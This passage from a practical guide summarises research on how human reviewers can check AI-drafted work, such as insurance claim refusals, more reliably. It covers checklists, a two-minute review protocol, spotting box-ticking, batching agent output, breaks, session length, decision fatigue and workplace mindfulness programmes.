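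Some of the imbalance will remain. A developer who rejects an agent's change still has to read the corrected version, and a schedule that leaves no time for this gives the developer a reason to accept the original change.

### Checklists of known errors

The emissions experiment also shows that a checklist should cover the rules for what counts as a valid answer. Participants caught only 31% of the figures that broke these rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. They caught 82% of the figures with simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category.

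Printed rules are therefore easy to ignore, and a checklist will probably work better if each item is an action, such as "Compare the treatment date with the date the policy ended" rather than "Dates checked". The team can start from the list of past errors it uses to sort drafts by risk, keep the few most common or harmful, and note where in the file to look for each.

A checklist can't replace knowledge of the subject. Only 21% of participants recognised that one of the AI's figures was correct, which required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A checklist can also draw attention away from errors that are not on it, so reviewers should finish with an open question, such as what else in the draft would matter if it were wrong. Beck and colleagues did not compare people with and without a checklist, so these suggestions are untested.

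### Structured reflection in medicine

*Deliberate reflection* is doctors' more thorough version of the counterargument that the Berkeley researchers proposed. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, the doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected if it were right but are missing. The doctor then thinks of other possible diagnoses and does the same for each.

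Listing what is missing may be especially useful with AI output, because omissions are hard to notice in a fluent draft. A reviewer of a refused insurance claim might list the documents a sound refusal would normally mention, then check whether this one mentions them.

The medical evidence is mixed. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews in which deliberate reflection was among the most effective and consistently successful ways to improve diagnostic accuracy. But in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 students diagnosed fictional patients either from first impressions or with a short or long form of guided reflection, and neither form made them more accurate.

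Experience may explain part of the difference, because someone who knows few alternative diagnoses has little to reflect on. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes work by Mamede and colleagues in which conscious deliberation made residents (doctors in specialist training) more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. Experience can't be the whole explanation, because in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reflection did make students better at diagnosing skin conditions. It did not bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, so a team shouldn't use a reviewer's confidence after a pause to decide whether a case needs a second reader.

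It is also unclear whether the residents improved because they reflected or because they had more time. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. This is only weak evidence that extra time alone doesn't improve judgment, since harder tables may take longer, but it is a reason to give reviewers a question to answer during a pause instead of making them wait.

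People in these medical studies questioned their own first diagnosis, whereas a reviewer of AI output questions an answer from software. This may be easier because the reviewer's pride is not at stake, or harder because the reviewer did not do the work behind the answer.

Counterarguments are also less useful when people don't believe them. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to argue against the prevailing view struggled to defend points they did not believe and produced superficial objections. A reviewer who can't think of a real objection can name a fact that would reverse the decision and check whether it is true. The same paper cites Chiang and colleagues, who had an AI system play devil's advocate in groups predicting risks. An AI devil's advocate could improve decisions under the right conditions,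 but it also gives the reviewer more AI text to evaluate.

### Being accountable for the decision

Writing down a reason makes reviewers more accountable, because someone may later ask them to defend it. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affected students in a flight simulation. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy showed less automation bias.

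In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable to the researchers had no clear effect. Pilots who felt personally accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people feel more responsible. Both experiments used automated flight aids much simpler than today's AI, so they are only indirect evidence about people who review AI drafts.

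Rewards for accuracy may not help much. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and few people could expect to win it, so a larger one might have worked. Attitudes to AI seemed to matter more. Participants who had expressed more negative views in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

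For a team, this suggests making reviewers accountable for accuracy and having a colleague regularly read some of their reasons. If managers ask for careful reasons but praise only the people who clear the most drafts, reviewers will probably prioritize speed.

### A two-minute protocol

The following protocol is for a consequential decision, after the reviewer has read the case and before he or she accepts the AI's answer. The times add up to two minutes:

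1. **Say what will happen (15 seconds).** Name who will be affected and whether anyone could undo the decision in time.
2. **Write the main assumption (25 seconds).** Complete the sentence "This is right only if ...".
3. **Write one counterargument (25 seconds).** Give the most believable reason the assumption may be false.
4. **Look it up (40 seconds).** Open the original document, not the AI's summary, and find the fact that settles the question.
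5. **Decide and give the reason (15 seconds).** Accept, reject or hold the case, and name the fact and where it appears.

Suppose an AI system has drafted a refusal to pay for an urgent operation on 12 March, saying the customer's policy lapsed on 1 March. The refusal could delay treatment, and a later apology would not undo the harm. The refusal is right only if the customer missed the payment due on 1 March and did not pay in time to keep the policy. The counterargument is that the customer may have paid late but within the grace period. The policy allows 14 days, and the payment record shows that the customer paid on 9 March, so the reviewer rejects the draft and writes, "Paid 9 March, within the 14-day grace period (payment record, policy section 4)."

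If the reviewer can't find the deciding fact in 40 seconds, the case goes on hold until someone has time to check it properly. Otherwise the time limit would push reviewers to accept whatever they couldn't check.

A reviewer who uses the protocol on ten drafts a day spends 20 minutes on it, so the daily limit should fall by about three drafts. Researchers have not tested this combination of steps, and two minutes per draft is a practical choice rather than a research finding. In the experiment with AI plans, two exercises together did not measurably reduce overreliance. A team that finds five steps too many should therefore keep only the assumption, the look at the original document and the written reason.

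### Looking back at the end of the week

Some errors are found only when a customer complains or a colleague notices a wrong figure. A team can review three or four of these cases in half an hour each week. The team opens each file as the reviewer saw it and looks for the earliest sign of the error. It then works out whether the reviewer misread that sign or never looked at it. For each case, the team changes one thing, such as a checklist item, the rule that classed the draft as low-risk, or the instructions to the AI.

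An error seems obvious once everyone knows it is there. Mixing one or two sound drafts into the review, without saying which they are, gives the team a fairer idea of how hard the error was to spot. The review should also include sound drafts that someone wrongly rejected, or people may conclude that rejecting is always safer.

Some evidence for this routine comes from hospitals. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, doctors used a guided form to review the cases of patients who had to return after being sent home. The doctors changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. They used the form to review their own decisions, so the result may not apply to checking AI drafts.

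The evidence for daily reflection is weaker than its popularity suggests. Global Network for Advanced Management's *The Power of Reflection at Work* (2015) claims that stopping to think would make people 23% more productive. It bases this on *Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014), a working paper last revised in 2023. The 2023 summary describes ten experiments with 4,340 people and does not mention the 23% figure. It says that reflecting on past practice can help people more than further practice, mostly when they are new to a task but have some experience to reflect on.

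The standing of one of its authors, Francesca Gino, is also a problem. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that she faced accusations of data fabrication and academic misconduct involving at least four studies. She denies the accusations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit. She has since asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026).

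The accusations became public in four posts on Data Colada, a blog that examines published research. One post, *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), discusses a paper on dishonesty and creativity, and another, *Forgetting The Words*, discusses one on networking. None of the four is about the reflection paper. The website Many Co-Authors collects her co-authors' accounts of where the data in their joint articles came from, but it does not vet them.

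None of this shows that the reflection data are wrong, but a team shouldn't rely on them until independent researchers have repeated the experiments. Even if the results hold, they are about learning a task, not spotting errors in an AI's work.

### How routines turn into box-ticking

Reviewers may write careful reasons at first, then discover that nobody reads them, start reusing sentences that worked before, and eventually fill in the reason after deciding. Long checklists make this worse, especially if many items don't apply to the case.

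The change shows in the wording. A reason such as "Refuse: last payment 2 February, grace period ended 15 March, treatment 20 March" could apply to only one case, but "Reviewed against policy, no issues found" would fit hundreds. Other signs are identical reasons on different cases, sentences copied from the AI's summary, and counterarguments that nobody would take seriously, such as "The customer might have made a mistake". Even clearer evidence is a checklist with every box ticked, including those for documents that are not in the file.

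A simple test is to shuffle ten written reasons and ask a colleague to match them to the ten cases they belong to. Someone guessing would get one right on average. If the colleague does little better, the reasons are too vague to show that anyone looked at the case. Reasons copied from the AI's summary would pass, so the colleague should also compare their wording with the summary.

A specific and well-written reason still doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the case. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) used software to find signs of reflection in students' writing, but cautions that these signs do not verify that any reflection took place. Telling real reflection from AI-generated text is also an unsolved problem. A reviewer can ask a chatbot for an assumption, a counterargument and a reason, and paste in all three. Asking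 the reviewer to open the file and point to the deciding fact is a better check, as long as it feels like an ordinary conversation between colleagues.

The team can also count how often the protocol changes a decision. At the insurance team's error and detection rates, ordinary review of 1,000 risky drafts would miss about 18 errors. If the protocol changes none of the 1,000 decisions, people are probably just filling in the form. Many changes would not prove that the protocol works, because in the experiment with AI plans, groups that revised their ratings more often were not always more accurate.

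When staff start giving vague reasons, stricter enforcement will probably make the reasons longer but no more thoughtful. The team should first ask for reasons on fewer cases and delete checklist items that have not caught an error in months. Someone should also read a few of the reasons every week and reply to them.

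## Arranging the working day: batching, breaks and length of review sessions

A six-minute review is harder to do well when messages and other AI tasks keep interrupting it. A team can reduce these interruptions by changing when people review, without giving them fewer drafts. There is fairly good evidence that such changes make people feel better, but much less evidence that they help people catch more errors.

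### What switching between AI threads costs

A reviewer who leaves a half-read insurance claim to answer an agent's question has to remember, on coming back, which documents they had read and what they were about to check. *Souffleur* (2026) summarises the usual explanation for why resuming is hard, which is that the goal of a suspended task fades from memory while attention is elsewhere, and that cues in the surroundings help to bring it back. In an experiment by Monk and colleagues, described in *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018), people programming a video recorder took longer to resume after long or complex interruptions.

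Speed is a poor sign that someone is coping with interruptions. Research cited in *Souffleur* found that people finish interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort.

Switching tasks can also harm work on the second task, because part of a person's attention stays on the unfinished first one. The management researcher Sophie Leroy calls this *attention residue*. Leroy and Glomb (2018), in *Tasks Interrupted*, found that it arises when people expect to be short of time once they return to the first task. According to UW Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024), these people overlooked errors in the second task and were less likely to choose the best option, while people who expected plenty of time found it easier to switch. A reviewer who leaves a claim unfinished with its deadline approaching may therefore miss errors in the next claim.

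AI agents add many short waits. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents, then observed 16 people making videos or small web tools with them. With an ordinary agent, the median wait was 76 seconds, and people left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits to answer email, shop or start other work. They then had two things to watch, since the agent might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, and one participant said, "your vigilance is everywhere".

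The researchers also tested a side chat that showed the agent's decisions and answered questions without interrupting its work. People using it left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits and felt less scattered, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The chat kept them on one task but didn't give them a rest. The study was small, and the researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, were testing their own design.

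Most users run one agent at a time, so staff who do the same are not behind, even if they think they ought to run several. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examined a week of activity on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in June 2026. About 67% of users with organisational accounts never ran two agents at the same time, and most of the others ran no more than two. OpenAI's own staff ran far more in parallel.

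### Collecting output for set times

To review in batches, the team has its software hold finished drafts and non-urgent questions until a set time, without notifying the reviewer of each one. The reviewer then looks through the whole list before opening anything. The set times should fall between tasks. *Counting the Wait* (2026) notes that interruptions at natural boundaries reliably disrupt people less than interruptions mid-task.

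The best evidence for batching comes from a study of phone notifications. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. In daily surveys, people who received them three times a day reported feeling more attentive and productive, less stressed and in a better mood than people who received them as usual. Batching email seems to have a similar effect. In an experiment published in 2015, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn found that people felt less stressed in a week when they checked email three times a day than in a week without a limit.

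These results are self-reported, and participants knew which schedule they were on. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity* acknowledges that the phone experiment included no objective measures of learning or memory. Handling phone notifications also differs from judging a draft. The results make batching worth trying, but they don't show that it will help reviewers catch more errors.

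Batching also lets a reviewer compare questions from several agents before answering any. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, built a mathematical model of agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They proved that scoring each question separately can't always identify the best one to answer first, because that depends on what else is waiting. In 864 simulated cases, their method, which considers tasks in pairs, cut the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

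The model also shows why an agent should look for an answer before asking, but not for long. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is in the records, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If *p* and *α* are both 0.5, the chance is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second and 10% for the third. A team might tell its agents to search twice, then add the question to the next batch and continue with other parts of the task. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, since it can keep working while the person answers. But the model doesn't include the effort of getting back into the context of each task, which is a large part of the problem for reviewers.

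### One thread at a time, with a note for the return

Within a session, the simplest rule is to finish with one draft before opening another, whether by accepting it, rejecting it, or putting it on hold with a reason. When an agent needs only a minute or two, the reviewer has too little time for a second task but can use the wait to decide what a correct result should contain. Some of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed tried to plan ahead during waits but couldn't write anything down without leaving the page, a problem that a paper notepad would solve. For a run of 20 minutes or more, the reviewer can start one other task and set an alert for the end of the run instead of checking repeatedly.

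For interruptions that can't wait, Leroy and Glomb propose a *ready-to-resume plan*, a note that takes about a minute to write and records where the person stopped, where to start again, and what remains difficult or undone. For a claim, it might read: "Policy and payment record checked. Next: treatment date on the hospital invoice. Still unclear whether the broker confirmed the late payment."

The University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018) describes the four studies behind this idea. The researchers examined the problem through a survey of 202 professionals and a laboratory experiment, and tested the plan in two more experiments, with 66 and 44 students. They interrupted the students during their first task and had them evaluate job applicants' résumés. Students who had written a plan remembered more from the résumés and made better decisions about them.

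The experiments tested only the second task, not whether the note helped people when they went back to the first. Leroy expects it would, and research on interruptions supports her, since rehearsing a goal and leaving visible cues both help people resume a task sooner. However, the samples were small, and writing 20 notes a day would take as long as reviewing three drafts. A team should first remove the interruptions it can and use notes for the rest.

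### Short breaks

Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, with 2,335 participants in total. They measured effects in standard deviations, which makes different scales comparable:

| Outcome | Average effect of a break | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| More energy | 0.36 | 913 |
| Less fatigue | 0.35 | 803 |
| Better performance | 0.16 (not statistically significant) | 1,132 |

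An effect of 0.36 means that a typical person who took a break felt more energetic than about 64% of those who did not. Performance improved significantly only on less demanding tasks, and more so after longer breaks. The researchers suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining work, which could include an hour of close reading.

Studies of medical work show a similar difference between how people feel and how well they perform. In *Take a break*, radiologists who paused during a two-hour session reading breast images were less tired than those who did not, but not significantly more accurate. The researchers note that their radiologists were experienced and that there may have been too few cases to show a difference. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomised study in which surgeons who took several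 short breaks during a three-hour operation were less tired afterwards.

That is reason enough to give people breaks, but a manager shouldn't promise that ten minutes away from the screen will raise the detection rate. What people do during breaks matters too. Albulescu and her colleagues cite research linking work-related activities during breaks to lower well-being, and stretching and exercise to less fatigue. So the employees in the Berkeley study who sent prompts over lunch probably got little rest.

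### How long a review session can last

European law limits airport security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, after which they take a ten-minute break or do a different task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the limit probably comes from older vigilance experiments and is not based on research on X-ray screening. They tested the limit for four months at an international airport. One group of 22 officers could screen for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others changed position after about 20. The airport's software regularly added images of fake threats to real baggage scans, so the researchers could count how many each officer caught.

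Both groups caught about 86% of threats. In the longer sessions, detection did not fall significantly over time when images arrived at a low or average rate. When images arrived quickly, officers sped up and caught fewer threats as the session went on. Buser and her colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 among officers who handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

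Officers in the trial could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the trial doesn't show that everyone can screen for an hour. They said afterwards that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. In an earlier simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no drop in performance over 60 minutes, with or without breaks, although officers who took no breaks reported more distress.

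The largest study of this kind, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analysed how 360 specialists read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, and most of the drop was in false alarms. The time they spent on each case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

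In signal detection terms, the specialists probably raised their criterion, but they were cautious enough at the start that the number of cancers they found did not measurably fall. This will not hold everywhere. Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which false alarms also fell over a session, but the number of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. Becoming less suspicious is safe for a reviewer who starts by questioning nearly everything, but not for one who already lets doubtful drafts through.

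Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues conclude that breast screening specialists should choose the length of their own sessions. The case for giving people who review AI output the same freedom is weaker, because they usually have less training and no second person reading every case. Sessions of about 30 minutes are a cautious starting point, and individual reviewers can work for longer if they stay accurate. The pace of the queue probably matters more than the exact session length.

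The rule for airport officers also allows a change of task instead of a rest. Albulescu and her colleagues describe a theory that people recover from a tiring task when they no longer face similar demands. Switching from reviewing AI-drafted claims to reviewing AI-drafted emails would therefore help less than switching to phone calls. The airport trial showed no sign that rotating every 20 minutes improved detection, so a team can rotate people less often and mainly for variety.

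### Whether decisions get worse during the day

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. Its most famous evidence is Shai Danziger and colleagues' 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings. The share of prisoners who received a favourable ruling fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then rose again after the judges' food break. Many people concluded that important decisions should be made in the morning.

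That conclusion depends on cases coming up in an essentially random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, were usually heard last before a break. According to Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, most critics argued that the effect was real but overestimated, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

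The theory behind the idea is also in doubt. The psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource that each decision depletes. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories tried to reproduce this depletion and found an average effect close to zero. *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue* describes another explanation, in which tiredness signals that effort might be better spent elsewhere. If that is right, a tired person may still be able to decide carefully when the decision seems worth the effort.

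Many studies in health care have nevertheless found that decisions change as the day goes on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including one in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in a shift. In its own data, from two million visits to Israeli military clinics, doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits between 8 and 9 a.m. and 8.0% between 4 and 5 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, though they were also 3.0% at noon. Antibiotic prescriptions and back X-rays showed no consistent trend.

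Gutman and her colleagues interpret the changes as decision fatigue, but the mix of patients may vary over the day. A soldier who wakes up with a fever will probably go to the clinic in the morning, and that alone could raise the rate of sick leave early in the day.

The Swedish study by Andersson and his colleagues deals with this problem better than most studies. They examined 231,076 calls to a medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care. The journal accepted their plan before they could access the data, so they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m., which looks like decision fatigue.

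The researchers then compared nurses who took calls during the same afternoon hours, some of whom had just started while others had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls. Callers reached either group more or less at random. The nurses who had worked longer did not give noticeably higher ratings or fall back on their usual rating more often. Comparing calls before and after breaks gave the same result. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

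This is strong evidence against a large effect that appears in every job within a few hours. But the researchers did not ask nurses how tired they were or check whether the nurses' ratings were correct, and software guided the nurses through each call. Clinicians interviewed for *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* believed that their decisions got worse during long shifts. They may be right about shifts longer than those in the Swedish study, or they may have felt worse and assumed that their decisions were worse too.

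The evidence therefore doesn't support a rule that decisions should be made in the morning. Morning decisions can still be convenient, because a reviewer who finds a problem at 9:30 has the rest of the day to get a missing document or ask a colleague. Holding an urgent case overnight so that the reviewer is fresher would be a mistake. It makes more sense to schedule consequential decisions for when the reviewer has enough time and no competing deadline, and to let people who concentrate better in the afternoon make them then.

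### A sample day on the insurance team

Each reviewer on the insurance team has 300 minutes for reviewing and a limit of 50 drafts. This is one way to arrange them:

| Time | What the reviewer does | Minutes of review |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Looks through the queue for urgent cases | 0 |
| 9:10–10:20 | Reviews refusals of urgent treatment and very large payments | 60 |
| 10:20–10:45 | Answers messages and calls customers | 0 |
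| 10:45–11:55 | Reviews new urgent cases, then the remaining high-harm drafts | 60 |
| 11:55–12:40 | Has lunch | 0 |
| 12:40–13:50 | Reviews new urgent cases, then other risky drafts | 60 |
| 13:50–14:20 | Does work that involves no AI output | 0 |
| 14:20–15:30 | Reviews new urgent cases, then other risky drafts | 60 |
| 15:30–15:45 | Takes a break | 0 |
| 15:45–16:55 | Reviews new urgent cases, then other risky drafts | 60 |
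| 16:55–17:00 | Writes notes on unfinished cases | 0 |
| **Total** | | **300** |

Each 70-minute block consists of two 30-minute sessions with a ten-minute break between them. At six minutes per draft, a reviewer can check ten drafts per block, including one from the random sample of low-risk drafts. If the reviewer left the day's five sampled drafts until the end and was tired by then, they might miss errors, and the team might conclude that the low-risk group is safer than it is.

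The times are a suggestion that no researcher has tested. Someone who finds half an hour too short to settle into the work could combine two sessions and take a longer break afterwards.

### When batches and breaks go wrong

The main danger of batching is that something urgent sits unread. *Calm Agent* (2026) describes the same trade-off in the design of AI agents, where grouping their requests means fewer interruptions but can delay urgent decisions. On the sample day, a draft arriving just after 10:45 could wait almost two hours, and one arriving just after 15:45 could wait until the next morning.

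With six reviewers, the team can put one person on duty for urgent drafts and change that person every half day. The duty reviewer finishes the current draft, which takes a few minutes, and then starts the urgent one, while the other five continue undisturbed. The duty reviewer's limit should be lower because switching takes time. The team also needs a short written definition of "urgent", or senders will soon mark everything urgent and the notifications will return.

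Large batches can also create the pressure that batching is meant to relieve. A reviewer who opens a list of 40 drafts an hour before a deadline is likely to rush. If drafts regularly remain at the end of a block, the team should assign fewer or add another reviewer rather than shorten the breaks, which would hide the problem.

Breaks fail most often because people fill them with work. A reviewer who starts an agent just before a break has a reason to keep checking on it, and will return to new output on top of the old queue. The team can agree not to start a run in the last few minutes before a break unless the result can wait until a later session. Managers have to follow the same rule and also avoid sending messages during breaks, since staff who get one at lunchtime will think they are expected to answer.

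Software records can show whether staff follow the schedule. Verdicts entered during lunch, prompts sent during breaks, and several drafts open at once are signs that they don't. Less time per draft towards the end of each session is harder to interpret, because the mammogram specialists became faster without missing more cancers. A colleague can recheck some drafts from the beginning and end of several sessions, and the team should shorten the sessions if the later drafts contain more missed errors.

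## Calming exercises and time with colleagues

Breaks give people time to recover, and many employers also offer courses or apps meant to keep them calm. There is reasonable evidence that some calming exercises lower strain, but very little that they improve people's judgement of AI output. A reviewer might feel much better after ten minutes of meditation and still approve the same wrong draft. Time with colleagues has been studied less, although a second reader can catch errors if they judge the case independently.

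### What the exercises involve

*Mindfulness* means paying steady attention to the present without judging it. People usually practise by sitting still, noticing their breathing and returning their attention to it when their mind wanders. *Monthly Trajectories of Mood Improvement Following a Workplace Mindfulness Programme* (Kise and Yoshihara, 2025) describes a course with three 90-minute workshops over eight weeks and ten minutes of daily practice. Many courses take more time. *Mindfulness‐Based Programmes for Work Performance* (Vainre, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 randomised trials of programmes that lasted about eight weeks on average and included 16 hours of guided meditation.

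Apps offer similar practice through recordings. *Digital Meditation to Target Employee Stress* (Radin, Vacarro and colleagues, 2025) studied employees who were given the Headspace app and told to meditate for ten minutes a day for eight weeks. The first 30 sessions covered the basics, and the next 30 covered stress.

The brief breathing exercise in *Meditation in the Workplace* (Williams and Polito, 2022) was a single ten-minute recording that directed listeners' attention to their breath and heartbeat without asking them to control either. Deliberately slowing one's breathing is a different technique, so results for one may not apply to the other.

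Stress-management and resilience training teach people to cope with pressure, for example by planning their time, relaxing or questioning unhelpful thoughts. Many programmes draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness or both. *Road to resilience* combined 11 randomised trials of such programmes and found a moderate improvement in resilience scores (0.44 standard deviations), though a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a person is less tired.

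### Whether they lower strain

In one of the larger trials, Radin and her colleagues recruited 1,458 employees of a university medical centre in California who were at least mildly stressed and had little experience of meditation. Half received a meditation app at once and half went on a waiting list. After eight weeks, stress had fallen by 5.8 points in the app group and 1.5 points in the waiting group, on a scale from 0 to 40. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a typical person with the app improved more than about 80% of those without it. Four months after the start, the reductions were 5.6 and 1.6 points. At eight weeks, the only follow-up at which the researchers measured burnout, it had also fallen more in the app group, by 0.39 standard deviations.

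The effect of meditation itself is probably smaller. People on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, while those with the app may have expected to feel better. About 20% of the app group dropped out, compared with 13% of the waiting group, and by four months only two-thirds of the app group answered the stress questionnaire. The app group meditated for an average of 3.4 minutes a day, and only 31 of the 728 followed the instruction to meditate for ten. Those who used the app for less than five minutes a day still reported a drop of 5.4 points, which suggests that something besides meditation helped.

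A trial is a fairer test when the comparison group also receives something. *Person-directed burnout intervention for nurses* describes a mindfulness trial by Lu and colleagues with 94 staff at a Chinese hospital, in which the comparison group received health advice and inspirational quotes by phone message. Emotional exhaustion fell in the mindfulness group and was still lower six months later. However, most of the participants in this research are health workers, who made up 64% of participants in the 49 randomised trials reviewed by Shoker, Desmet and colleagues (2024) in *Effects of standardized mindfulness programs on burnout*.

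The evidence is weaker for other methods and for longer periods. *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy in Clinical Practice* cites a 2016 review that found strong evidence for short-term benefits of workplace mindfulness, but inconclusive evidence for longer-term benefits and for relaxation exercises. What Works Wellbeing describes a review of workplace resilience training that reached only tentative conclusions because it found few studies, with small samples.

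### The British survey that found no benefit

William Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024) examined programmes run by employers, rather than by researchers in trials. It used survey answers from 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations to compare people who had taken part in programmes such as resilience training, mindfulness and well-being apps with people who had not. Participants were no better off on several measures of well-being.

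The New York Times' *Workplace Wellness Programs Have Little Benefit, Study Finds* (2024), by Ellen Barry, also reports that training in resilience and stress management appeared to have a negative effect. Only the chance to do charity or volunteer work was associated with better well-being, but people who are already content or have spare time may be more likely to volunteer.

A similar problem could hide a real benefit from the other programmes. Each person answered the survey only once, in 2017 or 2018. Suppose the people who join a course start with a stress score of 24, their colleagues start at 20, and the course lowers stress by four points. Both groups would score 20 in a survey afterwards, and the course would seem to have had no effect.

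Fleming tried to account for self-selection by comparing participants with non-participants among staff under a lot of stress at work, and again found no clear benefit. This makes self-selection a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out. Among the stressed staff, those who sought help may still have been worse off to begin with, and people a course had helped may no longer have counted as stressed.

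Larissa Bartlett, who designs and teaches mindfulness programmes, told the New York Times that the analysis used broad labels and recorded participation only as yes or no. Someone who opened an app twice could count the same as someone who finished a course. In *UK Study finds Workplace Mental Health Programs “Ineffective”*, Attridge (2024) argues that the study's methods can't support its conclusion and points to studies of counselling that followed people over time. His critique was published by the trade association for employee-assistance professionals, whose readers have a stake in the answer, but his objection to relying on a one-time survey is sound.

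Fleming responds that trials deliver programmes unusually well. He told the Financial Times, in *Employers re-examine wellbeing strategies* (2024), that the benefits of pilot schemes often disappear in ordinary workplaces. This is plausible because most people in the app trial needed at least one reminder to keep using the app, and few employers would phone staff who stopped using it. The trial and survey results can both be correct, since an app may help stressed volunteers whom researchers encourage but change little on average when an employer merely makes it available. An average can also hide benefits for some people and harm to others.

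### Whether calmer people judge better

Work performance is the nearest outcome to judgement that researchers have measured in many trials. Vainre and her colleagues focused on *task performance*, meaning the amount and quality of assigned work that people complete. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Trials | Average effect of mindfulness |
|---|---|---|
| With no programme, up to four weeks afterwards | 22 | 0.25 |
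| The same, employees only | 14 | 0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| With another programme meant to improve work | 4 | 0.12 (not statistically significant) |
| With no programme, 5 to 24 weeks afterwards | 13 | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

The researchers have very low confidence in the results, partly because all the trials behind the main result had a high risk of bias and 41 other registered trials had never reported results. They suggest that the gain in task performance may last beyond a month, but their later figure is close to zero. Courses taught in person had an average effect of 0.34, while the four trials of courses taken wholly or partly alone showed no benefit. The app that lowered stress among hospital staff may therefore not improve the quality of their work.

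Experiments on decisions are closer to what reviewers do. People often continue with something because they have already invested in it, a mistake called the *sunk-cost bias*. A reviewer who has spent 40 minutes correcting an agent's program may keep it when starting again would be better. Williams and Polito describe an earlier study in which 78% of students resisted this bias after a 15-minute meditation, compared with 44% of students who had let their minds wander.

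They didn't find the same effect. In their first experiment, 47 office workers heard the ten-minute meditation on one day and a recording about the English countryside on another. After the meditation, 38% resisted the bias, compared with 43% after the other recording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 119 students also found no significant difference. Meditation did make both groups slightly more willing to help colleagues. The experiments tested bias with only one or two imaginary decisions, so they could have missed a small benefit, but they are a good reason not to rely on the earlier result. *Calm and smart?* describes more favourable findings, including a study of only 18 people recovering from drug addiction and a survey in which more mindful students did better at gambling tasks. The survey doesn't show that meditation would help others.

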